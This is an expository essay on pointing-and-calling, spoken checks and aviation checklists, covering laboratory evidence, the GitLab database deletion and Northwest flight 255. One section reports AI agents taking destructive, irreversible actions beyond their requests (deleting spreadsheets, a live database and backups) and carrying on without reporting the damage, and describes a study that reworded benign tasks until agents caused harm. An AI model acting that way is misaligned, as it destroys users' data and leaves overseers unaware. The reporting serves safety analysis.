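# Pointing-and-calling, checklists and spoken checks: their effect on errors and their use in recording operators' caution

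## Checks that are made, spoken and recorded

Pointing-and-calling, checklists read aloud and spoken confirmations make an operator's checks visible or audible to other people. Japanese train crews point at a signal and call its state, pilots answer checklist items aloud, and some engineers name the target before they delete it. These practices are mainly meant to reduce errors. They may also have a second use, because cameras, microphones and logs can record the words and gestures. Developers train some AI models on recordings of people at work, and recordings that include these checks might show the caution behind an operator's actions as well as the actions themselves.

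Suppose an engineer has to delete an old database on one of two nearly identical servers. The other server holds the database that customers are using. The engineer glances at another screen to confirm that the right server is connected, then deletes the old database. The log records only the deletion, so a colleague who reads it later cannot tell whether the engineer checked first.

To check is to find out, before taking a step, whether the step's target is the intended one and is in the expected state. The engineer's glance was a silent check, meaning one that an operator makes by looking or thinking and that leaves no trace in ordinary logs or screen recordings, although an eye-tracker would have caught the glance. It would have become an externalized check if the engineer had also pointed at the server's name, said it aloud or typed it into a work log. The call is what an operator says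 aloud to state what he or she has checked.

### A deletion on the wrong server

Something very close to the example happened at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company ran its service from a primary database server, db1.cluster.gitlab.com, and kept a running copy on a secondary, db2.cluster.gitlab.com. Heavy load that evening broke the copying between the two. To repair it, an engineer emptied the data directory on the secondary, as the procedure required, and started copying everything across again, but the copying tool hung. At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left stray files behind and tried to empty the secondary's directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but it had already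 deleted about 300 GB.

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or only with great difficulty, such as deleting data without a backup. GitLab's engineers did not know that they were dealing with one. The storage for the company's supposed daily full backups was empty, because the backup program was an older version than the database and stopped with an error each time, and the mail system rejected the warnings. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab estimates that it permanently lost the records of at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. Operators often cannot tell, when they act, whether an action is reversible, which seems a good reason to check the target before any large deletion, even one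 that looks safe.

### Slips and routine work

The engineer who emptied db1 meant to empty db2. This was a slip, an error in which the intention is right but the execution goes wrong. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason distinguishes slips from mistakes, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula for the dose has made a mistake. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, counts the right action on the wrong object as a slip, which describes the engineer's error.

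The GitLab incident also involved a mistake in diagnosis. The copying tool was silently waiting for the primary to start sending, as it normally does, and had not failed because of stray files. Another engineer explained this only later. Emptying the secondary again would therefore have been harmless but pointless. Checking the server's name could have caught the slip, but not the faulty diagnosis. The same limit applies to any call that states only the target's name.

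Reason argues that competent people make these slips because of their skill, and calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". People carry out familiar sequences of actions largely automatically, with their minds on something else. They have to, because close attention to a habitual movement disrupts it. Reason gives the example of thinking about one's feet while running downstairs. If a worry or a distraction takes up the operator's attention at a point where the sequence could go two ways, the operator tends to follow the more practised one. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to such habits taking over. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

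More training may do little to reduce slips and lapses. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says they occur in highly trained procedures, where the person does not need to concentrate, and that training cannot eliminate them. It recommends better design. GitLab drew a similar conclusion and planned to change the command prompt on all its machines so that engineers could more easily tell which one they were using. NOPSEMA also recommends checklists and independent checking of finished work.

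Operators can also look at something and misread it. Train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that spot, and Reason connects errors of this kind with the Harrow rail disaster of 1952. He argues that in well-practised tasks, perception becomes less precise and people accept a rough match to what they expect. Server names that differ by a single character make this error easy, and an engineer who expects "db2" may glance at "db1" and not notice the difference. A quick glance is probably the kind of check most likely to fail. Pointing-and-calling is one attempt to make operators look more carefully. Before acting, the operator looks at the target, points at it and says its name or state aloud.

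### Four combinations

An operator may make a check or not, and may speak a call or not. The table sets out the four combinations for the engineer, assuming that a microphone is running alongside the server's log.

| | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| **Check made** | Silent check. The recording holds the deletion. | Externalized check. The recording holds the call, then the deletion. |
| **No check made** | Unchecked action. The recording holds the deletion. | Empty call. The recording holds the call, then the deletion. |

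The two recordings in each column are alike because a recording captures outward behaviour, not whether the engineer took in the server's name. In the left-hand column, a careful engineer and a careless one produce the same line in the log. The result usually does not distinguish them either, because a careless engineer will often be on the right server anyway. In the right-hand column, an engineer who reads the name and says "server two" sounds the same as one who says it from habit without taking in the name. The second engineer has made an empty call, meaning a call without the check it reports. Without the microphone, all four cases would leave only the same line in the log.

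The record is more informative when something goes wrong. If the engineer says "server two" and the log shows a deletion on server one, an investigator knows that the check either failed or never took place, though not which. Agreement between the call and the log is much weaker evidence, since it fits a real check and a call made out of habit that happened to be right equally well. Typing a command that prints the name of the connected server helps a little, because the name then appears in the record just before the deletion. This shows that the name was on the screen, but not whether the engineer read it.

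A recording without calls leaves out any caution that engineers exercised silently, while a recording with calls may show caution that they did not exercise. A rule that requires engineers to speak moves them from the left-hand column to the right. It may also move some from the bottom row to the top, by making people look who would not have looked, but recordings of the calls cannot show whether it does. Finding out requires counting errors with and without the rule.

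### Two purposes of a call

Having to say the server's name aloud may make the engineer read it properly and so avoid a slip. Someone who hears the call can also learn what the engineer has checked, or claims to have checked.

Preventing an error and informing others are separate effects, and it is easy to get one without the other. An engineer working alone at night, with no recorder running, may well work more safely by saying the server's name aloud, but nobody else learns anything from it. A good silent check also prevents the error without informing anyone. An engineer who writes "confirmed server two" in the work log after the deletion informs colleagues, perhaps truthfully, but too late to prevent a mistake. A call made without checking prevents nothing, and may be worse for the listener than silence because it removes a reason to go and look.

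The requirements for an informative call depend on who will use it. A colleague in the room can stop the engineer, so the call has to come before the action and be specific enough to contradict, such as "deleting on server two" rather than "all good". An investigator arrives afterwards and needs a record of the words and when they were spoken.

A model trained later may also use the record. Demonstration data are recordings of what people saw and did in a task, used to train a model to act. In the most direct method, behavioural cloning, developers train the model to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the recording contains up to that point. The two-server log would give the model an example with an open connection followed by a deletion, but without the glance that made the deletion safe, so the model could not learn from it when to look.

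This use of a call has become more pressing with the spread of computer-use agents, AI models that operate software by clicking, typing or running commands. Such agents have deleted files that should have been kept, after harmless requests such as to tidy up. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 66 ordinary desktop tasks and used language models to reword the instructions. They ran an agent on each version and revised the wording for up to ten rounds until the agent did something harmful. Automated judges rejected wordings that were unrealistic or that asked for the harm. One request that passed was to merge the columns of two spreadsheets into a new file and then clean up the Desktop, and the agent deleted the two original spreadsheets. Requests for a clean or minimal end result formed the largest group of harmful cases for both of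 the models whose cases the team sorted. They made up 31 of 87 human-verified cases (35.6%) with Claude 4.5 Opus and 100 of 437 cases (22.9%) with the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, where people had verified only a sample.

These are shares of prompts that the researchers reworked until harm appeared, so they do not measure how often everyday requests end badly. Jones and colleagues counted a case only if the agent appeared to pursue the harmful step deliberately, which excluded slips such as clicking Delete when it meant to click Save. The agent that removed the spreadsheets selected the files it meant to remove, but its plan was wrong. A call naming the files would not have caught this; the agent needed to check whether the user still wanted them. The study did not examine how developers had trained the models, so it does not show whether missing checks in training data played any part.

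Some cases outside the laboratory look more like the two-server example. In April 2026 an agent doing a routine task in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Asked why, it wrote "I guessed instead of verifying", according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*. Text that a model generates after an action is weak evidence of what led to it, but a bystander would have had almost no time to step in, so any useful check had to come before the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the hosting company initially thought the data were lost but later restored them. In November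 a law professor who had asked Claude to renumber some pages lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

It is hard to say how common such deletions are. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Deletion accounted for 39% of those 207. Where the reports made the outcome clear, 40% of the losses could not be fully recovered, and where they described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on in 68% of cases as if nothing had happened. People are far more likely to post about disasters than about uneventful use, so the collection shows how bad the harm can be but is of little use for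 estimating how often it occurs. For a rough comparison, reviewers for *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents maintain and repair computer infrastructure, flagged three destructive file operations in 515 logged trials. One was the deletion of live data from a database replica that the agent was supposed to be repairing.

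## Pointing-and-calling: procedure, error rates and mechanisms

Pointing-and-calling replaces a glance with a short, fixed routine. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) teaches it as part of hazard-prediction training, which teaches workers to spot dangers before they cause accidents. In MHLW's guide to the training methods, *ＫＹＴの手法*, the worker looks at the target, keeps the left hand on the hip, stretches out the right arm and points with the index finger while naming what needs checking. The worker then raises the right hand to the ear and considers whether the target is as it should be. Once sure, the worker swings the hand down towards the target and says *yoshi* ("good").

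The guide labels the moment when the hand is at the ear *ma*, a pause. This is the only step in which the worker has to decide anything, and probably the easiest to skip, because the worker can raise and lower the arm without stopping. The engineer with the two servers would point at the name in the command prompt, say "server two", stop with the hand at the ear to compare the name with the job, and say "good" before typing the deletion. A microphone would record the two calls and the gap between them, but not whether the engineer made the comparison.

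Many workplaces use a looser version. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical form without the pause at the ear or the closing *yoshi*. Calls also differ in how much reading they require. In *Why Japan's Rail Workers Can't Stop Pointing at Things* (Richarz, 2017), a Japanese train driver checking the speed points at the speedometer and says "speed check, 80". The driver has to read the dial, or guess well, to get the number right. In an example from The Japan Times, a conductor whose train has stopped says "Ten-car stop position, OK!", a fixed phrase that the conductor could say without looking.

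The timing also varies. *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, Takahashi and Haga's study of the routine's effect on memory, says that workers in industrial plants may point and call when they read the work order, when they face the device and again after operating it. In care facilities, where a loud voice and large gestures may be out of place, MHLW suggests touching the object silently instead. This keeps the check and perhaps some of its benefit to the worker, but a microphone would not record it. MHLW also distinguishes pointing-and-calling from a group exercise in which a team points at a slogan and chants it together to build team spirit, without checking anything.

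### Origins and spread

The practice began in the cabs of steam locomotives, where the driver called out each signal and the fireman, who tended the boiler, called back to confirm it. According to one story, which The Japan Times repeats with some caution, it started with a driver named Yasoichi Hori, who was losing his sight and feared he would pass a signal by mistake. By 1913 a railway manual had made "call and response" part of the job. Richarz credits the railway administration in Kobe with developing the method. Crews added pointing later, probably in the second half of the 1920s, and Japanese National Railways first required it for signal calls in 1970, according to Nishiue's *Pointing and Calling*, an account by a former conductor.

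Hori's fireman could look at the signal and object. On the ten-car Tokyo trains described in The Japan Times, the driver at the front and the conductor at the back each call out alone in their cabs. Nobody else hears the calls, so their effect on the speaker has become the main reason for making them.

From the 1980s the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association taught the method to other industries as part of a wider programme against accidents. Nishiue lists manufacturing, construction, energy and logistics among the industries that now use it, and Japanese hospital staff point at drugs and prescriptions as they prepare them. Workers do not always follow rules that require the method, however. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, saw it in none of 70 building-site tasks that required it.

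New York's subway adopted a version of pointing-and-calling in 1996. France's state railway and China's high-speed lines have since added pointing to their training, and East Japan Railway teaches it to operators in Indonesia. Railways in Taiwan and the subway in Toronto use versions of it, but it remains uncommon outside Asia. The psychologist Shigeru Haga, who has run several of the main experiments, wrote that it seemed hard to get workers in Japanese factories overseas to do it. Kazumi Tabata of the safety association told The Japan Times that Europe and the United States had put more emphasis on changing machinery and systems, and Japan on making operators more accurate. GitLab's plan for a clearer command prompt is an example of changing the system.

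### Error rates in the laboratory

The earliest experiment appears to be a preliminary study that Kiyomiya, Ikeda and Tomita published in 1965. According to Shinohara and colleagues, participants responded to one of five visual signals, shown in random order. Before responding, they pointed and called, only pointed, only called, or did neither. Pointing-and-calling significantly reduced errors.

People who promote the method today usually cite a later test from Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. MHLW prints the test's results with the date 1994.

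| Before pressing the button | Errors per 100 presses | Share of errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pointing nor calling | 2.38 | 100% |
| Calling only | 1.0 | 42% |
| Pointing only | 0.75 | 32% |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 | 16% |

These figures almost certainly come from the first of two experiments in Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. The task and the four conditions match, and Haga had worked at the national railway's research institute. Richarz attributes the well-known "85 percent" reduction to a 1996 study, while The Japan Times attributes it to the institute's research in 1994, which is probably when the institute ran the test. The two sources should therefore count as evidence from a single experiment.

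Haga (2017), in *How can psychology contribute to safety?*, describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four conditions. Coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants pressed the button of the matching colour as quickly and accurately as they could. People who pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than those in every other condition. Pointing alone also reduced errors, as did calling alone, though the effect of calling alone was not statistically significant. Response times did not differ significantly between the conditions, even though pointing and speaking take time.

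Neither MHLW's chart nor Haga's review gives the number of participants, which matters because errors were so rare. At the lowest rate in the table, 1,000 presses produce about four errors, so one or two more would change the percentage considerably. Calling alone reduced errors by 58%, but the reduction was not statistically significant, which suggests that the researchers had few errors to count or that participants differed widely. The advantage of combining pointing and calling looks fairly secure, but the exact size of the reduction, 84% on these figures, looks uncertain. Calling, the part a microphone picks up, has the weakest support when people do it without pointing.

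A rough calculation shows no sign that pointing and calling strengthen each other. Calling alone left 1.0/2.38, or 0.42, of the original errors, and pointing alone left 0.75/2.38, or about 0.32. If the two worked independently, these shares would multiply, so using both would leave about 0.13 of the original errors, or 0.32 per 100 presses. The observed rate was slightly higher, at 0.38. The two effects may overlap a little, but the gap is less than one error in 1,000 presses and could easily be chance.

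Two other results suggest that the effect extends beyond the basic task. Shinohara and colleagues report that, in the second 1996 experiment, pointing-and-calling also reduced wrong responses prompted by an improper signal. In *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) found that pointing-and-calling still reduced errors under time pressure, although participants paid less attention to the pointing itself.

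The percentages are much harder to interpret for real work. Participants who did not point or call made a mistake about once in 42 presses, because they were hurrying through many similar choices. Train crews mostly check simple things, such as the colour of a signal, and seldom get them wrong. If a worker slips once in 10,000 actions and the routine still removes 84% of slips, it prevents one error in about 12,000 actions. That may well be worth a few seconds per action when the error could kill someone or destroy data, but no worker would notice the improvement. There is also little reason to expect the same 84% reduction. A routine that reduces errors in hurried choices between colours may help less when someone is wrongly sure of being on the right machine, as the GitLab engineer was.

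### Why it might work

Researchers have offered five main explanations for how pointing-and-calling might reduce errors. Pointing may draw the eyes to the target, calling may fix it in memory, using several senses may make errors easier to notice, moving and speaking may keep the worker alert, and the whole routine may delay a hasty action. Which parts a worker can leave out depends on which of these explanations are correct.

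The railway institute tested each explanation with a separate task. *メルマガ「運輸安全」* (2010), a safety newsletter from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the five experiments, using material from the institute's Masayoshi Shigemori. These appear to be the experiments that Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) later published in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*. Participants did each task with and without pointing or calling, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

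**Gaze.** The clearest evidence on gaze comes from another study, Haga's *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*. Twenty students wearing an eye-tracker watched a row of seven frames. A triangle or square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of the outer frames, then another appeared in the middle frame, and the students clicked if the two matched. Half of the students pointed at every shape, and none spoke. Their gaze reached the outer shape in 95.7% of trials with pointing and 75.2% without, and stayed there for 0.45 seconds with pointing and 0.37 without. Accuracy was almost the same, at 97% with pointing and 98% without, because Haga designed the task to be easy enough to do without looking closely.

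On the last trial the outer triangle had a small gap at its tip. Haga expected the students who pointed to notice it more often, but only three out of ten did, compared with two out of ten in the other group. Groups this small could reveal only a very large difference, so the result does not rule out that pointing helps people notice things. But it shows that people can point at an object and still miss something odd about it. Similarly, Reason's drivers who saw a red signal as green because they expected green were looking in the right direction.

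Pointing may help more when the target has a close lookalike. In *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*, Mitobe and Higuchi (2016) had 16 people decide as quickly as possible whether a particular drug was among four displayed names. When participants pointed, they looked at each name more often and for longer, but they made fewer errors only when the display held a single similar name. Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that pointing helps when errors are already fairly common. The finding is encouraging for an engineer choosing between "db1" and "db2", who also faces one lookalike, but it comes from very few people.

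The railway institute's own test of gaze is harder to interpret. Twenty-nine people were timed as they counted dots scattered on sheets of paper, and they were more accurate when they pointed. Pointing helps people remember which dots they have counted, which has little to do with seeing a single target better.

Drawing the eyes to one place may also have a drawback. Miyazawa, Nakahira and Okamoto (2016), in *Measurement of eye-moving and error-preventing effect in case of finger-pointing and call*, set out an experiment on drivers pulling away from the kerb. They predicted that drivers who pointed at each mirror would notice things elsewhere more slowly or miss them. A railway signal stays in one place and the operator has time to check it, whereas pedestrians and other cars keep appearing around a driver.

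**Memory.** Calling seems to help people remember simple things for a short time. In the institute's test, 48 people watched a series of coloured circles and pressed the button for each colour, either calling the colour or staying silent. After about 11 circles, they had to say whether an earlier colour matched the last one. Calling improved their answers about the circle just before the last but worsened their answers about the one three back. Naming each colour may have interfered with how they kept several in mind.

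Takahashi and Haga tested a task closer to industrial work. Sixteen students read an instruction for four seconds, such as the name and model number of a motor and the speed to set. After a short distracting task, they picked the device from 16 that differed only in model number and typed in the setting. Students who had pointed at the instruction and read it aloud made fewer errors overall because they remembered the setting better, but they were no better at picking the right device. Some said pointing-and-calling had seemed to hinder them.

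This is relevant to the two servers because the engineer also chose wrongly between near-identical devices. However, the students had pointed at the instruction, not at the devices. Mitobe and Higuchi's participants pointed at the names they were choosing between and did better, at least when there was one lookalike. The two studies differ in other ways too, but together they hint that pointing at the server itself would prevent more slips of this kind than reading the work order aloud.

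Workers may also want to remember later whether they did something, such as locking a door. In *日常生活における無意識記憶に対する記憶促進効果の測定方法*, Hirono and Mori compared the effects of calling and doing nothing on memory of routine acts like this, mainly to find out whether their method could measure the difference.

Calling may reduce errors by engaging several senses. A person who names a colour aloud hears the word as well as seeing the colour, and may notice that it does not fit the action. The institute tested this with 118 people, its largest sample. Circles appeared once a second, and participants had to press a button for black circles, which were most common, but not for the occasional white ones. Those who called out the colours made fewer wrong presses.

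This is good evidence that calling can prevent hasty presses, but not that hearing one's own voice causes the effect. Speaking also takes time, and people who press slightly later are less likely to do so before they have registered the colour. To separate the effect of hearing one's voice from that of the delay, an experiment would have to compare speaking aloud with silent mouthing or with an equal pause.

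**Alertness.** The institute also tested whether the routine keeps people awake. About 20 people watched a screen for an hour. Once a minute a signal appeared that they had to ignore, and occasionally one appeared that required a button press. In the second half-hour, people who pointed with a bent arm and spoke at a moderate volume made fewer errors than people who did neither, but people who stretched out the arm and called loudly made more errors than either group.

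The version that produced more errors closely resembles the one MHLW teaches, with a straight arm and clear voice. MLIT attributes the extra errors to fatigue and warns that frequent checks with big gestures may make people careless. But one signal a minute does not sound exhausting, so self-consciousness or distraction may also have contributed. MLIT still recommends a straight arm and a loud voice when a worker is likely to drift off. That may be reasonable for a few checks spread over a shift, but this experiment does not support it.

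The simplest explanation is that pointing delays people's answers. In the institute's last experiment, 25 people saw two numbers, with the smaller value printed in larger type, and had to choose the one that was larger in either value or type size. The rule changed from trial to trial. Pointing lowered the error rate about as much as making people attend to the task for one second before they answered. With only 25 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two methods, but the result suggests that in some tasks the delay matters more than the gesture.

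The 1996 experiments do not settle this question. In the eye-tracking paper, Haga wrote that the response times in these experiments gave the delay explanation some support, but the 2017 review reports no significant difference in response times between the conditions. The earlier remark may refer to the second experiment, with the improper signals. There could also be a real difference that was too small for the significance test to detect.

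Richarz writes that even less enthusiastic workers benefit from the routine, but gives no measurements. This is plausible if most of the effect comes from delay, since even an inattentive call takes about a second. If the effect depends on reading the target or comparing it with the plan, an inattentive worker benefits much less. The laboratory results do not settle the question, because participants knew that someone was watching and had done the routine for an hour or two at most, rather than for years.

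Delay cannot explain all the effects of pointing-and-calling. Shinohara and colleagues had 20 people judge pairs of digits by one of three rules. A cue announced the rule, and in some trials participants pointed at the cue and called it. When the rule kept changing, they responded faster after pointing-and-calling. Accuracy did not change, but it was already high, with only 199 of 7,992 responses wrong. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that the routine helps people bring the right rule to mind. The routine also affected preparation time, so the quicker responses do not mean that the whole task went faster. They add that it is useful where accuracy matters more than speed, but can overload workers who must perform it at very many signals.

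### Evidence from workplaces

The most widely quoted result from real work comes from the New York subway. A conductor in the middle of each train opens the doors, and a black-and-white striped board hangs halfway along each platform. If the board is directly opposite the conductor's window, the whole train is alongside the platform. Since September 1996, conductors have had to point at the board before opening the doors. They do not have to call anything, so the result is evidence only about pointing.

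Amanda Kwan, a spokeswoman for the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), told Richarz that incidents of trains stopping in the wrong place fell by 57% within two years. Several sources have repeated the figure, including Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right*. It compares the periods before and after the rule on one subway, and Kwan gave no counts. The fall could have been from 700 incidents to 301 or from 7 to 3, and a fall from 7 to 3 could easily be luck. Managers also tend to introduce new rules after a bad spell, when the count would probably drop anyway.

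A more basic difficulty is that the conductor does the pointing, while the train operator at the front decides where the train stops. The MTA's explanation of the boards, quoted in Now I Know's *Safety Zebras*, describes a train operator who pulls up short or slides too far. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, likewise discussed New York's rule on overrunning or stopping short of a platform as a matter of the train operator's conduct. Pointing can stop the conductor from opening the doors onto a tunnel wall, so a count of those openings would be a far better test of the rule.

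Pointing could still have affected where trains stopped. Operators may have taken more care because they knew somebody would check every stop. Kwan may also have meant, or the MTA may have counted, only cases in which a badly placed train opened its doors. There is no way to tell without a definition.

The MTA also made sweeping safety changes after a drunk motorman crashed a train in 1991 and killed five people, according to Now I Know. In 1996, the year of the pointing rule, the NTSB raised crew fatigue with the subway after another accident. One train operator had told investigators that crews "all took naps at work during the midnight tour". Better rested or more closely supervised operators would stop their trains more accurately even without pointing, so the 57% figure doesn't show how much pointing helped, or whether it helped at all.

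Pointing also makes New York's rule easier to enforce, because a supervisor on the platform can see a pointed finger much more easily than a glance. In Mental Floss' *What Are Subway Conductors Always Pointing At?*, one conductor said that "they don't trust us to just look" and that the first question after doors are wrongly opened is whether the conductor pointed. However, a conductor who points from habit, without paying attention, would also satisfy the supervisor.

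Few studies have measured the effects of pointing-and-calling in Japanese workplaces. Sudo and Kiyohara wrote in *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue* (2020) that earlier studies had all used screens or simulated work, and that theirs was the first to intervene on a real production line. Thirty workers at a drug factory used pointing-and-calling as usual for ten days, for instance to check the type and weight of ingredients before adding them to a tank. After a five-day break, they did it three times as often for another ten days.

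Nobody made a recorded error in either period, but this is almost no evidence about safety, because the site normally reports only 16 to 18 accidents, incidents and near misses a year, or a little over one every 20 working days. Workers did report more fatigue. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their arms 2.4 points more tired, their eyes 2.9 and their minds 3.9. These increases are small, and some of them may reflect the time of year or the workload, since there was no comparison group. They fit the institute's finding that too much of the routine can backfire. Sudo and Kiyohara recommend dropping less important checks when a workplace adds new ones.

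*Intraoperative Time-Out to Promote the Implementation of the Critical View of Safety*, a 2021 study of 343 gallbladder operations, asked surgeons to stop for five seconds before clipping or cutting the duct or artery. During the pause they pointed out the anatomical landmarks and named them to an assistant. This is a promising use of pointing and calling because the action is irreversible and the check is specific. But the study cannot separate the effect of pointing and calling from the effects of the pause and of having an assistant watch.

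Individual stories have the same weakness. Soon after starting to work alone, Nishiue skipped the call that confirms the time and signalled a departure a minute early. Nishiue took this as proof of the value of calling, and perhaps the call would have prevented the mistake, but the driver noticed it and kept the train where it was. Flight Safety Australia mentions the very low death rate on Japanese railways, but those railways also have modern signalling and automatic train stops, so one cannot tell from the death rate how much the pointing contributes.

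Getting better evidence would take years at a small site. If pointing-and-calling halved the drug factory's 17 or so events a year, researchers would need nearly three years with it and three without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could find out much sooner on a large subway by counting wrong door openings and introducing pointing-and-calling on some lines several months before the others.

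## Checklists read aloud in cockpits and operating rooms

A train driver calling out alone in the cab checks only their own work. On an airliner, one pilot reads a checklist item aloud and another answers, so a second person hears the call and can look at the same instrument. Surgical teams have adopted this practice, and researchers have compared patients' outcomes with and without it, a comparison nobody has made for airline passengers.

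### The Model 299

Pilots used written reminders long before they had modern checklists. In 1911 the US Army's rules required the pilot and the mechanic to inspect an aeroplane separately before each flight, and in 1918 a British squadron commander listed the pressures and temperatures to look for in a Bristol Fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013). Instructors mostly expected pilots to memorize such lists.

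That began to change after 30 October 1935, when Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, pitched up too steeply, stalled and crashed. Two of the five men on board died of their injuries. The aeroplane had a lock for its elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. The investigating board concluded that the crew had taken off with the lock engaged (National Museum of the US Air Force, *Model 299 Crash*, 1935). In most of its positions, the lock would have kept the pilot from climbing into the seat or the aeroplane from leaving the ground, so somebody would have noticed it. In the remaining position, everything seemed normal until the aeroplane was in the air.

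Air Corps staff then wrote checklists for takeoff, flight and landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that by leading to these checklists, the crash "almost unquestionably has saved thousands of lives". This is plausible, but the magazine gives no count.

The board could not tell whether anyone had tried to release the lock. The pilot may have forgotten, or pressed the handle only partway, or pressed it fully without the pin coming out. In the last two cases, a pilot who remembered pressing the handle could have honestly answered "unlocked". Moving the control column would have revealed the problem in all three cases. A checklist item is therefore safer if the crew must answer it by checking the state of the aircraft rather than by recalling what somebody has done.

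### Do-lists and challenge-response checklists

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA by Degani and Wiener (1990), describes two main ways to run a checklist. With a do-list, one pilot reads out each item in turn, and the other sets the control and announces its new position. With a challenge-response checklist, the pilots first set all the controls from memory. One of them then reads out each item, both look at the control or instrument, and the other announces its state. Most airlines preferred the challenge-response method or used it for most of the flight, with do-lists for a few stages such as starting the engines.

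The names of the checklist methods have since changed. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), most US operators use a "do-verify" method for normal checklists and "challenge-do-verify" for abnormal and emergency ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells its inspectors not to approve do-verify for emergencies unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works. This is probably because pilots set controls reliably from memory only when they do so every day, and few ever face a real engine fire.

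Degani and Wiener identify two kinds of redundancy, or built-in backup, in the challenge-response method. Set-up redundancy comes from doing the work from memory and then verifying it against the list. Mutual redundancy comes from the pilots watching each other. A do-list can keep the mutual redundancy, but it has no set-up redundancy because the pilot does each task only when prompted by the reading of its item.

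### One item: flaps before takeoff

Flaps are panels that extend from the back edge of the wing, and slats extend from the front edge. They give the wing enough lift at the low speeds of takeoff and landing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) describes how Northwest Airlines wanted its DC-9-82 crews to check them.

The first officer could extend the flaps from memory once the aircraft had left the parking area. The taxi checklist then began with "Flaps". The first officer read this item out, checked that the flap handle was in the right position, the indicator matched the handle and the slat light was on, and then called the setting, for example "flaps 11". The captain looked at the indicator and, if it showed that setting, repeated the call.

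The table compares this procedure with a do-list in which the second pilot also looks.

| What goes wrong | Challenge-response checklist | Do-list |
|---|---|---|
| First officer forgets to extend the flaps from memory | Reading "flaps" exposes the omission | Does not arise, since the list prompts the setting |
| An interruption makes the crew skip the "flaps" item | The flaps are probably already out | The flaps stay in |
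| First officer sets 5 degrees but calls "11" | Captain can see the wrong reading | Captain can see the wrong reading |
| Both pilots have the wrong setting in mind | They agree on the wrong number | They agree on the wrong number |
| Nobody starts the list | The flaps are out only if someone remembered them | The flaps stay in |

Set-up redundancy catches the error in the second row. Degani and Wiener single out this failure, noting that a skipped item can easily go unnoticed when a do-list is interrupted. Mutual redundancy catches the error in the third row. Neither helps when both pilots took the wrong number from the takeoff chart, for the same reason that calling a server's name would not have corrected the faulty diagnosis at GitLab.

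Some invented numbers show how much set-up redundancy could reduce errors. Suppose a first officer forgets the flaps on one flight in 1,000, and a crew skips the "flaps" item equally often. With a do-list, the flaps stay in on one flight in 1,000. With a challenge-response checklist, both lapses have to happen on the same flight, which would be one flight in a million if they were unrelated. But they often have the same cause, since a radio call at the wrong moment can make the first officer forget the flaps and the captain forget the list.

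### Northwest 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, struck a light pole beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have cleared the pole by about 600 feet if the flaps and slats had been set for takeoff.

The first officer would normally have extended the flaps just after leaving the parking area, but at about that time he was listening to a new recorded weather report. The airport had also switched runways, so he then had to look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the shorter one. The captain missed a turn. Northwest crews usually finished the taxi checklist within the first minute or two of taxiing, and by the time these pilots had dealt with the interruptions, they were well past that point. The NTSB believes they thought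 they had completed the checklist.

The captain was supposed to call for the taxi checklist, and the first officer was supposed to ask about it if he did not, but neither did. Other checklists follow a specific event, such as the cabin door closing or the last engine starting, but a crew can run the taxi checklist at almost any point on the way to the runway. An alarm should also have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but it had no electrical power, and the investigators could not establish why.

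The airline had removed another safeguard eight months earlier. From May 1985 until December 1986, while the airline was moving "flaps" from the before-takeoff checklist to the taxi checklist, the item was on both. The crew of flight 255 never ran the taxi checklist, but they did work through most of the short before-takeoff list. If "flaps" had still been on it, they might well have noticed that the flaps were not set.

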